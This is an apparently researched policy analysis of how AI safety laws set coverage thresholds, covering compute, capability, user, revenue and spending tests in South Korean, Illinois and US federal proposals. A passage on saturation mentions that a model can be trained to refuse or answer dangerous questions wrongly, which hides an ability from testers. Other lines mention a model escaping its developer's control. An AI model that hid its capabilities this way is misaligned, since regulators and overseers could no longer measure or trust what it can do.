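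IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* objects that the cutoff is ten times higher than Europe's and will cover very few models. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, calls compute thresholds blunt and prefers oversight based on performance.

The results go to the ministry. The act does require some companies to publish the main points of their risk management online, but Eichen describes that as part of separate rules for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has promised a one-year grace period before it imposes any.

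In August 2026 the detailed rules for Article 32 were still a draft. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, commented on them in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026). The draft counts data preparation and fine-tuning toward the total, but lets developers leave out operations that didn't substantially improve the model. Failed runs might therefore not count, although BSA complains that the draft never defines a substantial contribution.

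The draft also closes the gap that Massachusetts's SD 1909 left for fine-tuned models. If one firm trains a model with just under 10^26 operations and a second firm's fine-tuning takes the total above that, the second firm could have to meet all the duties. BSA objects that the second firm knows least about how the original model was made, while the firm that made it would have no duties. BSA wants the second firm to be responsible only for risks its own changes create. A government study group that includes BSA is due to consider whether compute is still the right measure.

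### A fixed score

Neither H.R. 8094 nor the Korean decree contains a capability score, but the scale in Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper illustrates how one might work. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on this scale, and the best models have improved by about 0.69 units a year since April 2024. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method.

Suppose a legislature had set its threshold at 2.65 when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. If the best open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months, an open model would have crossed the threshold around December. Anyone could then download and fine-tune it, and the result would also be above the threshold. If the law treats people who fine-tune a model as its developers, a student who did this on a rented chip might have to publish a safety framework.

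Firms that train their own models would take longer. With equally good methods and data, the formula in Ho and colleagues' paper gives the gap between two developers as:

gap = 0.168 × ln(leader's compute / follower's compute)

Better methods and data add 0.297 units a year without more compute. The table applies both figures to the imaginary developers from the previous section. It sets the threshold at the score of the leader, which used 5 × 10^26 operations for training.

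| Developer | Training operations | Gap to the leader | Time to reach the leader's present score without more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient giant | 6 × 10^25 | 0.36 | 14 months |
| Prolific mid-sized firm | 2.5 × 10^25 | 0.50 | 20 months |
| Cheap follower | 5 × 10^24 | 0.77 | 31 months |

These times are as uncertain as the estimates they are based on, and they don't account for distillation, which would shorten them. Even so, a threshold that covers one developer today would cover all four in under three years.

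A fixed capability score covers more developers as later models reach it. This is the right result if a legislature wants to cover everyone whose models reach a fixed level of danger, because the later models are just as capable as the first. But if it wants to cover only the leading developers, the score soon covers far too many.

### A line set at a distance from the best model

A relative threshold would move with the best model. If it were set 0.4 units below that model, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate, it would cover the leader and the efficient giant but not the mid-sized firm or the follower. The same firms would stay covered as long as every developer improved at the same pace.

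The line would also keep rising, by about 2.1 units over three years, which is twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A firm could then release a model much more capable than GPT-5 and still be exempt. Any danger posed by GPT-5's level of capability would remain even after another developer built a better model.

A single release could also change who is covered. If the leader's next model were 0.3 units better, the efficient giant would fall 0.66 units behind instead of 0.36 and would lose its duties without having changed anything. If the best model were unreleased and its developer kept the score secret, no one else could calculate the line.

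### Saturation and deliberate underperformance

A benchmark can no longer rank the best models once they answer nearly every question correctly. This problem, called saturation, is much worse for a relative line than for a fixed one. If ten developers' models all score 98%, nobody can tell how far the others are behind the best. A fixed line only has to separate the models above it from those below, and an old test can still do that, provided its pass mark corresponds to a real danger. If the questions are much easier than the dangerous task, harmless models will pass too.

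Officials would then need a new test and a way to convert the old threshold to it. A combined scale makes the conversion easier because it puts results from all the tests in the same units. But its method estimates all models' scores together, so new results can shift old scores slightly and move a developer across the threshold even if its model hasn't changed.

Developers can also aim for a low score. They could leave virology papers out of the training data, and a regulator would have little reason to object because this makes the model safer. They could instead train the model to refuse dangerous questions or answer them wrongly, which hides the ability without removing it. H.R. 8094 addresses this by covering models that someone "could easily" modify to perform well. A tester applying that rule would have to fine-tune the model and see whether the ability returns, which requires more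 access than the public chatbot provides.

General capability is harder to hide than specific dangerous capabilities, because a firm that made its model worse at coding and mathematics to score below a general-capability threshold would lose customers. Legislators therefore face a trade-off, since tests of specific dangers are more relevant but easier to fail on purpose.

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that a model can't fall below it just because it was trained more efficiently. A threshold at Grok 4's score, for example, would also have covered DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which fell far below every compute threshold. This advantage justifies some difficulty with testing, especially if the capability trigger is added to one based on compute or spending. That other trigger would cover the leading developers whatever their test results, so the capability trigger would have to work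 only for the rest.

### Counting users

User counts are useful triggers for harms that grow with an audience, though they don't measure whether a model is dangerous. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, would require developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States to publish a "model behavior specification" if minors might foreseeably use their products. This document explains how the model should behave, which rules it must never break and whose instructions take priority. Developers of language models designed mainly for children would have to publish one regardless of how many users they had.

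The 25 million threshold is based on average monthly users over the preceding twelve months. Suppose a company with no earlier users launches a chatbot in January and has 100 million users every month. Its average reaches 25 million at the end of March. It then has 120 days to produce the document, which is due at the end of July. The count combines users of similar products and of affiliates. It includes only people who log in or connect through the developer's programming interface. The FTC could write more detailed rules on measurement.

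Ball would require a safety framework from developers that, together with their affiliates, spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the preceding 36 months, regardless of how many users they have. This averages $333 million a year, a third of the amount in the sample wording Ball wrote with Ramakrishnan. The prolific mid-sized firm, which spends $400 million a year, would reach the threshold after two and a half years, while the cheap follower would never reach it by spending $50 million a year.

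The split makes sense because a chatbot that harms children does more damage as more children use it, while a model that helps build a weapon can do damage with a single user. A developer might sell such a model to a few hundred laboratories and stay far below 10 million users.

A test based on user counts misses any model that a developer keeps to itself. Such a model has no customers or downloads, but staff may use it to write code, run experiments or train its successor. Thieves could steal its parameters, and it could cause damage inside the company if it escaped the developer's control. California requires safety frameworks to address internal use for such reasons. Ball's draft would too, and its spending test applies before a developer has any users.

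H.R. 8094 doesn't cover models used only inside the company that developed them, even if they meet its compute criterion, because it applies only to those who provide a model or services from it. A company could train a model with 10^27 operations and use it for its own research for a year, and it would have no obligations to the FTC under the bill until it had a customer.

South Korea's act may have a similar gap. Eichen defines an AI developer under the act as an entity that "develops and provides" AI. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that at a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so falls outside the act. Kang didn't claim this reading was correct, but wanted the definition clarified to rule it out. A company that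 used an unreleased frontier model only for its own research could try the same argument.

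## Combined tests in Illinois and Congress, 2026

Legislators still had no capability test they could trust in 2026, so most went back to compute and financial tests and combined them. The compute test identifies the developers of frontier models, and the financial test determines how much each developer must do. The year's proposals differ mainly in which finances they count and in what they require of a developer that meets the compute test but not the financial one.

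### Illinois adds an audit at $500 million

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act applies to developers that train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations and develop, deploy or operate it at least partly in Illinois. The operation count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications after the main run. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The law firm calls these definitions "materially identical" to California's and New York's.

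A developer below the revenue threshold has three main duties. Before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not punish safety staff who report dangers.

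A developer above the threshold must do all of that and also publish and follow a safety framework. Every quarter, it must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. It must file a yearly statement of who owns it and pay a share of the state's costs. It must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act. No other American law required such an audit when Illinois passed the act. The filing duty begins on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

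Illinois's audit requirement makes the revenue threshold matter more than it does in California. A firm that passes $500 million in revenue in California has to publish a document that most firms of its size had already written. In Illinois it also has to find and pay auditors who understand frontier models, and Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first.

Using the preceding calendar year makes the test easy to check, because the accounts for that year are closed, but it also delays the duty to publish a framework. If a company with a model above the cutoff earns $100 million in 2028 and $2 billion in 2029, it has no duty to publish until 2030, because the test for 2029 uses its 2028 earnings.

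### The Great American AI Act draft exempts firms below $50 million

On 4 June, after the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill called the Great American AI Act. The draft kept the cutoff of 10^26 operations and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), largely kept the states' definition of a large frontier developer. But a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue even to count as a frontier developer.

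The draft therefore sorted companies with a model above 10^26 operations into three groups. Those with revenue of $50 million or less had no frontier-model duties. Those between the two revenue thresholds had to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also had to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed verification organisation to audit them twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the transparency and audit rules would expire after three years.

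The blog post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* supported the lighter duties for the middle group because they would give the government some information about firms that aren't yet large. But it said the group probably had few members, since "basically everyone is either a 'large' or nothing". This is plausible because 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at the chip prices assumed earlier, and a firm that can pay this usually has either large sales or generous investors. The post also pointed out that the revenue floor would exempt a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell.

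The floor would have left fewer developers covered than the state laws did. The draft would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected the laws of California, New York and Illinois to be among those most affected. A company with $40 million in revenue and a model above the cutoff has to publish transparency reports under the state laws, but would not have had to publish anything under the draft.

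Under the draft, the director of the government's AI standards centre would have recommended updates to the definitions every year from January 2028. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, the rules would have expired at the end of 2029, leaving time for only two sets of recommendations. The House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours of the draft's release.

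### The FRONTIER Act measures spending over three years

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, turning one part of their draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the revenue floor for frontier developers, so anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties. For the higher tiers, it adds a spending test and measures revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of affiliates.

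| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, public registration, quarterly report on internal use |
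| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

A developer must meet both financial conditions to enter a tier, and it must also fulfill the duties of the tiers below. In the large tier, an auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. In the very large tier, a verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough that the expected benefits of the developer's models outweigh their catastrophic risks.

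Spending decides almost every case in the large tier. The revenue threshold works out to less than $17 million a year, so it mainly exempts laboratories with almost no sales. The spending threshold works out to $333 million a year, the same as in the draft statute Ball published in 2025.

The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, recommends the same in its blueprint for federal law (ARI, 2026). California, by contrast, lets developers choose their own danger levels and mitigations. A framework that must meet a federal standard costs more to write and follow, so a threshold that mistakenly covers a harmless developer burdens that developer more.

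The 36-month total moves developers into the large tier sooner than the Illinois test would, because the bill recalculates it on the first day of every month. A new laboratory that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, spends $800 million a year on AI and earns $30 million a year would reach $1 billion in spending after 15 months and pass $50 million in revenue after 20. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, if the act had been law for at least a year. In Illinois, it wouldn't become large until its revenue had grown more than sixteenfold. A firm also stays in its tier for some time after it cuts its budget, because each month's spending counts toward the total for three years.

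The bill defines spending more carefully than Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording did. It counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats them in its accounts. The conglomerate in the earlier example, which bought $3 billion of chips and used half their time for training, couldn't reduce its total by spreading the purchase over five years. It would still have to separate spending on training from spending on serving customers. But the choice between purchase price and depreciation matters less over three years. With salaries included, the purchase price gives a total of $2.7 billion and depreciation gives $2.1 billion, and both put the conglomerate in the large tier, far below the very large one.

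The definition also includes spending on any kind of AI, such as research on self-driving cars, so a company doesn't have to decide which of its researchers work on general models. An ordinary carmaker still isn't covered, because the spending test applies only to a company that has also trained a frontier model or begun training one.

But the spending test doesn't cover every firm that the states cover. Suppose an app company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, earns $600 million a year and spends $250 million a year on AI. California, New York and Illinois would all treat it as large. But its AI spending over three years would be $750 million, too little for the FRONTIER Act to require it to publish a framework. The states couldn't require one either. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the act would bar states from imposing new duties on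 frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, and the clause is aimed at those three state laws.

The post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill would create the first federal registry of frontier developers, open to the public and limited to the large tier and above. A public list makes it easier to notice a missing company. It is less useful for checking compute counts, because a developer that calculates its own total at 9 × 10^25 operations may be correctly absent from the list, and the bill has no procedure for verifying that calculation.

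### A power to raise thresholds but never to lower them

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise but not lower the compute cutoff and the financial thresholds by regulation. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the figures, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A new figure takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

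The section also calls for thresholds that cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude others, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of training, and inflation. This is very close to aiming to cover everyone whose models reach a fixed level of danger, which would be a reason to lower a compute cutoff as algorithms improve.

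Suppose that on the day the act becomes law, every model above 10^26 operations can help someone build a biological weapon and no model below it can. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same capability will take about 2.8 × 10^24 operations two years later. Under the criterion, the cutoff should then fall to about that figure, but the Under Secretary can only raise it or leave it alone. The published finding would be that no increase is warranted, and the bill doesn't require any mention that a decrease is warranted.

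A cutoff meant to follow the leading developers does need to rise. At Epoch AI's projected growth of 4.6 times a year, the largest training run would be about 21 times larger after two years, so the cutoff would have to rise from 10^26 to about 2.1 × 10^27 operations to keep pace. Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary make that change but provides no obvious ground for it, because a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can still cause harm after a competitor trains a larger one.

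One reading of the bill might give an official grounds to raise the cutoff, but the argument is weak. Help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if the help is "not publicly available". When open-weight models can give the same help, an official could argue that another model of that strength adds no risk and should fall below the cutoff. But the bill separately disregards publicly accessible information only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, so the drafters apparently didn't want one model's availability to excuse another. The argument also wouldn't work for a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself or escapes its developer's control.

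The power and the criterion therefore suit different aims, and together they serve neither very well. They would work if Congress had initially set a figure too low and models just above it proved harmless. They would also let the dollar amounts keep up with inflation.

Small developers and publishers of open models fear a regulator who can extend the requirements to them, which is a political reason to let the regulator narrow the statute's coverage but not widen it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, described an early critic who accepted that the bill wouldn't kill open-source AI but objected that "the regulator could move the thresholds". Section 3(f) largely addresses that fear, because no regulation under it could bring in a developer that the statute leaves out.

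An official who dislikes the law could still raise the figures until it covered hardly any developers. The Under Secretary would have to take public comments and give reasons that fit the criterion, and a developer's critics might challenge those reasons in court. But thezvi worried that enforcement would depend heavily on one appointee. The bar on new state duties would also prevent states from covering developers that the appointee excluded.

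### Anthropic's draft and a cutoff ten times lower

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a test that combined 10^25 operations with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or $1 billion in yearly research spending. Illinois and the House sponsors at the time kept their threshold at 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers cover only developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold.

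By October, the company was circulating a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, in Congress. Politico published the text on 16 October, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft reportedly sets its compute cutoff at 10^25. Press coverage focused on two other figures, harm to more than 50 people and $1 billion in damage. Those figures determine when the government may block a model but don't affect which developers the bill covers.

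Most of the evidence suggests that the draft bill keeps the framework's financial test, which matters a great deal to start-ups. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in its framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said that the bill "closely matches" the framework, in a collection of reactions by thezvi. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), cites the financial test when explaining the rules' scope.

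None of the reports quotes the draft's coverage clause, and Baker Botts attributes the test to the framework alone. The draft also differs from the framework elsewhere. Bores thought it weaker on several points, including developers' internal use of their models. Still, the critics thezvi quotes were looking for ways Anthropic had lightened its own duties, and dropping the financial test would instead have extended the bill to many more companies. The draft probably keeps the test, but the reports don't confirm this.

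The framework also recommended that a government agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year, but the draft may have dropped that recommendation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi, called rulemaking "almost nonexistent" in the draft and "very strong" in the FRONTIER Act. If he is right, the agency probably could not raise or lower the cutoff, which would stay at 10^25 until Congress passed another law. Starting with a cutoff ten times lower would delay the effect of efficiency gains by one or two years on most estimates.

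The table applies the 2026 tests to the four imaginary developers used earlier, the young laboratory, and the thrifty app company. It is based on three assumptions: each developer has had its current revenue and spending for three years, the Great American AI Act's revenue thresholds are annual, and its upper threshold is $500 million.

| Developer | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | 10^25 with Anthropic's financial test | 10^25 alone |
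|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Large | Large | Very large | Covered | Covered |
| Young laboratory | Lighter duties | None | Large | None | Covered |
| Thrifty app company | Large | Large | Lighter duties | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient giant | None | None | None | Covered | Covered |
| Prolific mid-sized firm | None | None | None | None | Covered |
| Cheap follower | None | None | None | None | None |

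Every test covers the leader, and none covers the cheap follower. Results differ for the young laboratory because the tests measure money differently. Its spending of $2.4 billion over three years puts it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but at $800 million a year it falls below Anthropic's $1 billion spending threshold. Its sales are also below the thresholds in both the Anthropic and Illinois tests.

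The efficient giant is the best argument for a lower cutoff. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably fall in the same range, since Epoch AI estimates that each used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in training. A cutoff of 10^25 would still be too high to cover the cheap follower or DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

### Would 10^25 reach start-ups?

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, attacked the lower cutoff on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument. Leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, so a cutoff of 10^25 would also cover developers of much less capable systems. Rich laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small rivals can, so a rule meant for the most advanced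 systems might protect the companies that build them from competition.

Sacks had already made the broader charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using regulation for its own commercial benefit, and of damaging start-ups by encouraging state laws. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* of July 2025 had included such an exemption for start-ups and very small companies, based on revenue or research spending.

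Sacks's objection is strong against a cutoff of 10^25 operations with no other condition. At $2 an hour for a chip, that many operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at or above that level by mid-2025. The prolific mid-sized firm in the table would have the same duties as a company with ten times its budget.

The objection is much weaker against Anthropic's June proposal. A firm that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research would have no duties, even if it trained ten models above the cutoff. The EconoTimes article doesn't mention a financial condition, so it is unclear whether Sacks thought that the draft lacked one or that it wouldn't protect start-ups for long. He could fairly say the second about a fast-growing company, because one that earns $200 million and grows by 60%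 a year passes $500 million in two years. By then, though, it should be able to afford to write a safety framework.

The dispute is also about what the cutoff is for. The gap between 10^25 operations and the largest training runs matters if the law is meant to cover the leading developers, but very little if it is meant to cover everyone with a dangerous model, because what a model can do doesn't depend on how much larger the leader's is. A developer using 10^25 operations and the methods of late 2026 might match a model that took 10^26 a year or two before. To answer that concern, Sacks would have to show that such models are safe, not just that they are smaller than the leaders' models.

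Anthropic would have to comply under any of these tests, and a lower cutoff would extend the same duties to some of its competitors. The financial condition exempts the smallest competitors but still covers a firm with just over $500 million in AI revenue, far less than Anthropic earns.

### The position in December

Two more proposals appeared in the autumn without a published bill. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports from "frontier labs" but gives no figure for deciding which labs qualify. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the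 text.

Jacobs said that the SAFE AI Act would be "built to adapt as the technology changes", which may mean that an agency could change its thresholds, though the announcement doesn't mention such a power. Jacobs and Beyer also sponsor H.R. 8094 and may bring part of its capability trigger into the new bill. The sponsors have already decided that the Act will set a minimum and leave states free to adopt stronger protections. A state could then presumably keep a lower threshold and cover a developer that the federal law missed.

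In the Senate, majority leader John Thune worked on a separate bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported in October that the three had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. A Reuters report, quoted in *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, said the negotiators wanted the government to be able to block "certain AI models that are deemed unsafe". Neither account gives the test for which models or developers the bill would cover.

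The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, require more incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

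The change to state laws could greatly affect which companies are covered. Under the July text, the thrifty app company would lose its state duty to publish a framework. It would keep that duty if the new version spares stricter state laws and a law counts as stricter because it covers more companies. The report mentions no change to the compute cutoff, the spending tiers or the power to raise them.

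The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it hasn't enacted will lapse, including the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 8094 and the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will need a new number and committee referral. Nobody has introduced the Great American AI Act, Anthropic's draft or the SAFE AI outline, so they have no formal status to lose. Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that gave their draft much of its chance of passing, though Klobuchar will be in the majority.

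In October, thezvi feared that the outgoing Republican majority would use its last weeks to override state laws in return for weak federal rules. By 1 December, however, the main technology dispute over year-end legislation was about exporting AI chips to China. The state thresholds therefore remain in force. New York's act and the first part of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the federal bills lapse, and both set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

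## Exemptions for start-ups, universities and open-weight releases

A bill can expressly exempt start-ups, universities and open-weight developers, or it can set a threshold that they don't reach. An express exemption lasts until the legislature repeals it, but developers that are exempt only because they fall below a threshold can lose the exemption as they grow or as computing gets cheaper.

Four of the American bills rely almost entirely on their thresholds. The table lists what each one says expressly.

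| Bill | Start-ups | Universities | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |
| Illinois SB 315 | No exemption | No exemption, though the act may not reach public universities | No exemption |
| FRONTIER Act | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |
| H.R. 8094 | No exemption, but help and a three-month grace period | No exemption, and the bill expressly covers nonprofits | Exempts "fully open-source" models |

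Utah's HB 286 also spared small firms through its thresholds. It covered developers above 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state senate. The administration was already challenging state AI laws, and sparing start-ups evidently wasn't enough to satisfy it.

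### The case for sparing young firms

H.R. 8094, a bill in the U.S. Congress, comes closest to an express exemption for start-ups. It would give small businesses and businesses less than a year old compliance templates, meetings with an FTC technical adviser, and three months without penalties. After that, they would face the same rules as large companies such as Google. Because the age test does not depend on ownership, a six-month-old subsidiary of a large company would seem to qualify too.

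Advocates of exempting start-ups argue mainly from fixed costs. The newsletter Amuse on X wrote in September 2026 that a firm with $5 billion in revenue can absorb delays and keep a scarce assessor on retainer, while a laboratory of 12 engineers can't. It cited a Cato Institute study that describes audits and impact assessments as natural opportunities for large firms to capture regulation. It also warned that an order to stop development could put a small developer out of business, because investors and engineers would leave before the legal case ended.

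Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a Washington panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This supports a single national rule more than an exemption for small firms, since a national rule could still cover them.

The fixed cost matters more when the compute cutoff is lower. Suppose a safety framework and a yearly audit cost $2 million. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million in computing at the prices used earlier, so compliance would add 1.4% to the developer's computing bill. At a cutoff of 10^25, the same $2 million would add 14%.

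The newsletter also concedes that the FRONTIER Act requires only firms in its top tier to use licensed verifiers. A firm in the tier below might still have to compete with the largest firms for the few auditors who understand frontier models.

The counterargument is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales, since a firm too young to have revenue can still have a model worth stealing. The bills' own wording supports this. Under the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official text of SB 315, a catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and three of those four activities need no customers.

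### A laboratory that has spent $2 billion and sold nothing

Suppose a laboratory has spent $2 billion on AI over three years and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but has earned nothing. Neither Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act would make it publish a safety framework. Illinois wouldn't treat it as a large frontier developer because it has no revenue. The laboratory has spent twice the $1 billion required for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but that tier also requires more than $50 million in revenue.

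A smaller frontier developer that uses its models only internally would have few other duties. It would not have to publish a transparency report, because that duty applies when a developer deploys a model. Nor would it have to send the government quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, because only large developers must do so. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could restrict its work in an emergency.

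The Michigan bill has no revenue condition. The model's computing would cost about $280 million, so the bill would cover the laboratory for a year after the laboratory finished training it.

The result under the FRONTIER Act depends on whether "and" or "or" joins the two financial conditions. Comparing the laboratory with two other developers that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations shows the effect of changing that word. One is a university that takes in $6 billion a year and has spent $200 million on AI over three years. The other is a small company that has earned $60 million and spent $300 million on AI over the same period.

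| Test for the heavier duties | Laboratory without revenue | Rich university | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: revenue above $500 million last year | No | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act: revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | No | No | No |
| The same two figures joined by "or" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Yes | No | No |

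Changing "and" to "or" would cover the laboratory, but also the other two. The act's revenue threshold is very low, which does little harm as long as a developer must also pass the spending test. If revenue alone were enough, nearly every frontier developer with a product would count as large.

An "or" test therefore needs a higher revenue threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal sets one of $500 million a year, but it also applies its $1 billion threshold for research spending to a single year. If the laboratory had spread its $2 billion evenly over three years, it would have spent about $667 million a year and been exempt. Congress would get a better result by deleting the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition and keeping the 36-month spending test.

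Representative Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November 2026 but had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Real laboratories have come close to this position. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and began selling a fine-tuning service that October. Fundraising totals don't show how much a company has spent, and neither company publishes its accounts or its training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether either had passed the FRONTIER Act's compute cutoff or spending threshold by 2026.

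A developer can also have customers and still fall below a revenue test while it builds some of the best models in the world. Anthropic has said that its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Its chief executive has put the figure a year earlier at about $100 million. If revenue grew by the same percentage every month in between, the total for 2024 was:

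($1,000 million − $100 million) / ln 10 ≈ $390 million

That is below the Illinois threshold of $500 million. If revenue instead grew by the same dollar amount every month, the total was about $550 million, which is above the threshold. The first pattern is more typical of a young company, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have counted as large in 2025 had the Illinois act been in force. That year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the two models that Epoch AI then estimated at more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic had published a safety framework voluntarily since 2023, but no law would have required it to follow that framework until 2026. The FRONTIER Act's test would almost certainly have covered Anthropic by early 2025, because it had earned more than $50 million and spent well over $1 billion.

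### Universities

None of the four bills exempts universities, and so far universities have not needed an exemption. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, at the speed assumed earlier, so a university with 500 such chips would need 16 years. At a cutoff of 10^25, it would need about 19 months, still longer than most research projects could use a shared machine.

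This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. On the earlier estimate, 10^26 operations will cost about $35 million in four years. A rich university could pay that, and a chip company or a government could donate the computing before then.

A revenue test wouldn't help a university like Harvard, which took in about $6.5 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, thirteen times the Illinois threshold, with almost none of it from AI. If Harvard trained one model above the cutoff, it would have the same duties as OpenAI, including a yearly audit. A spending test fits better because it would leave Harvard in the lighter tier until its AI spending reached $1 billion over three years.

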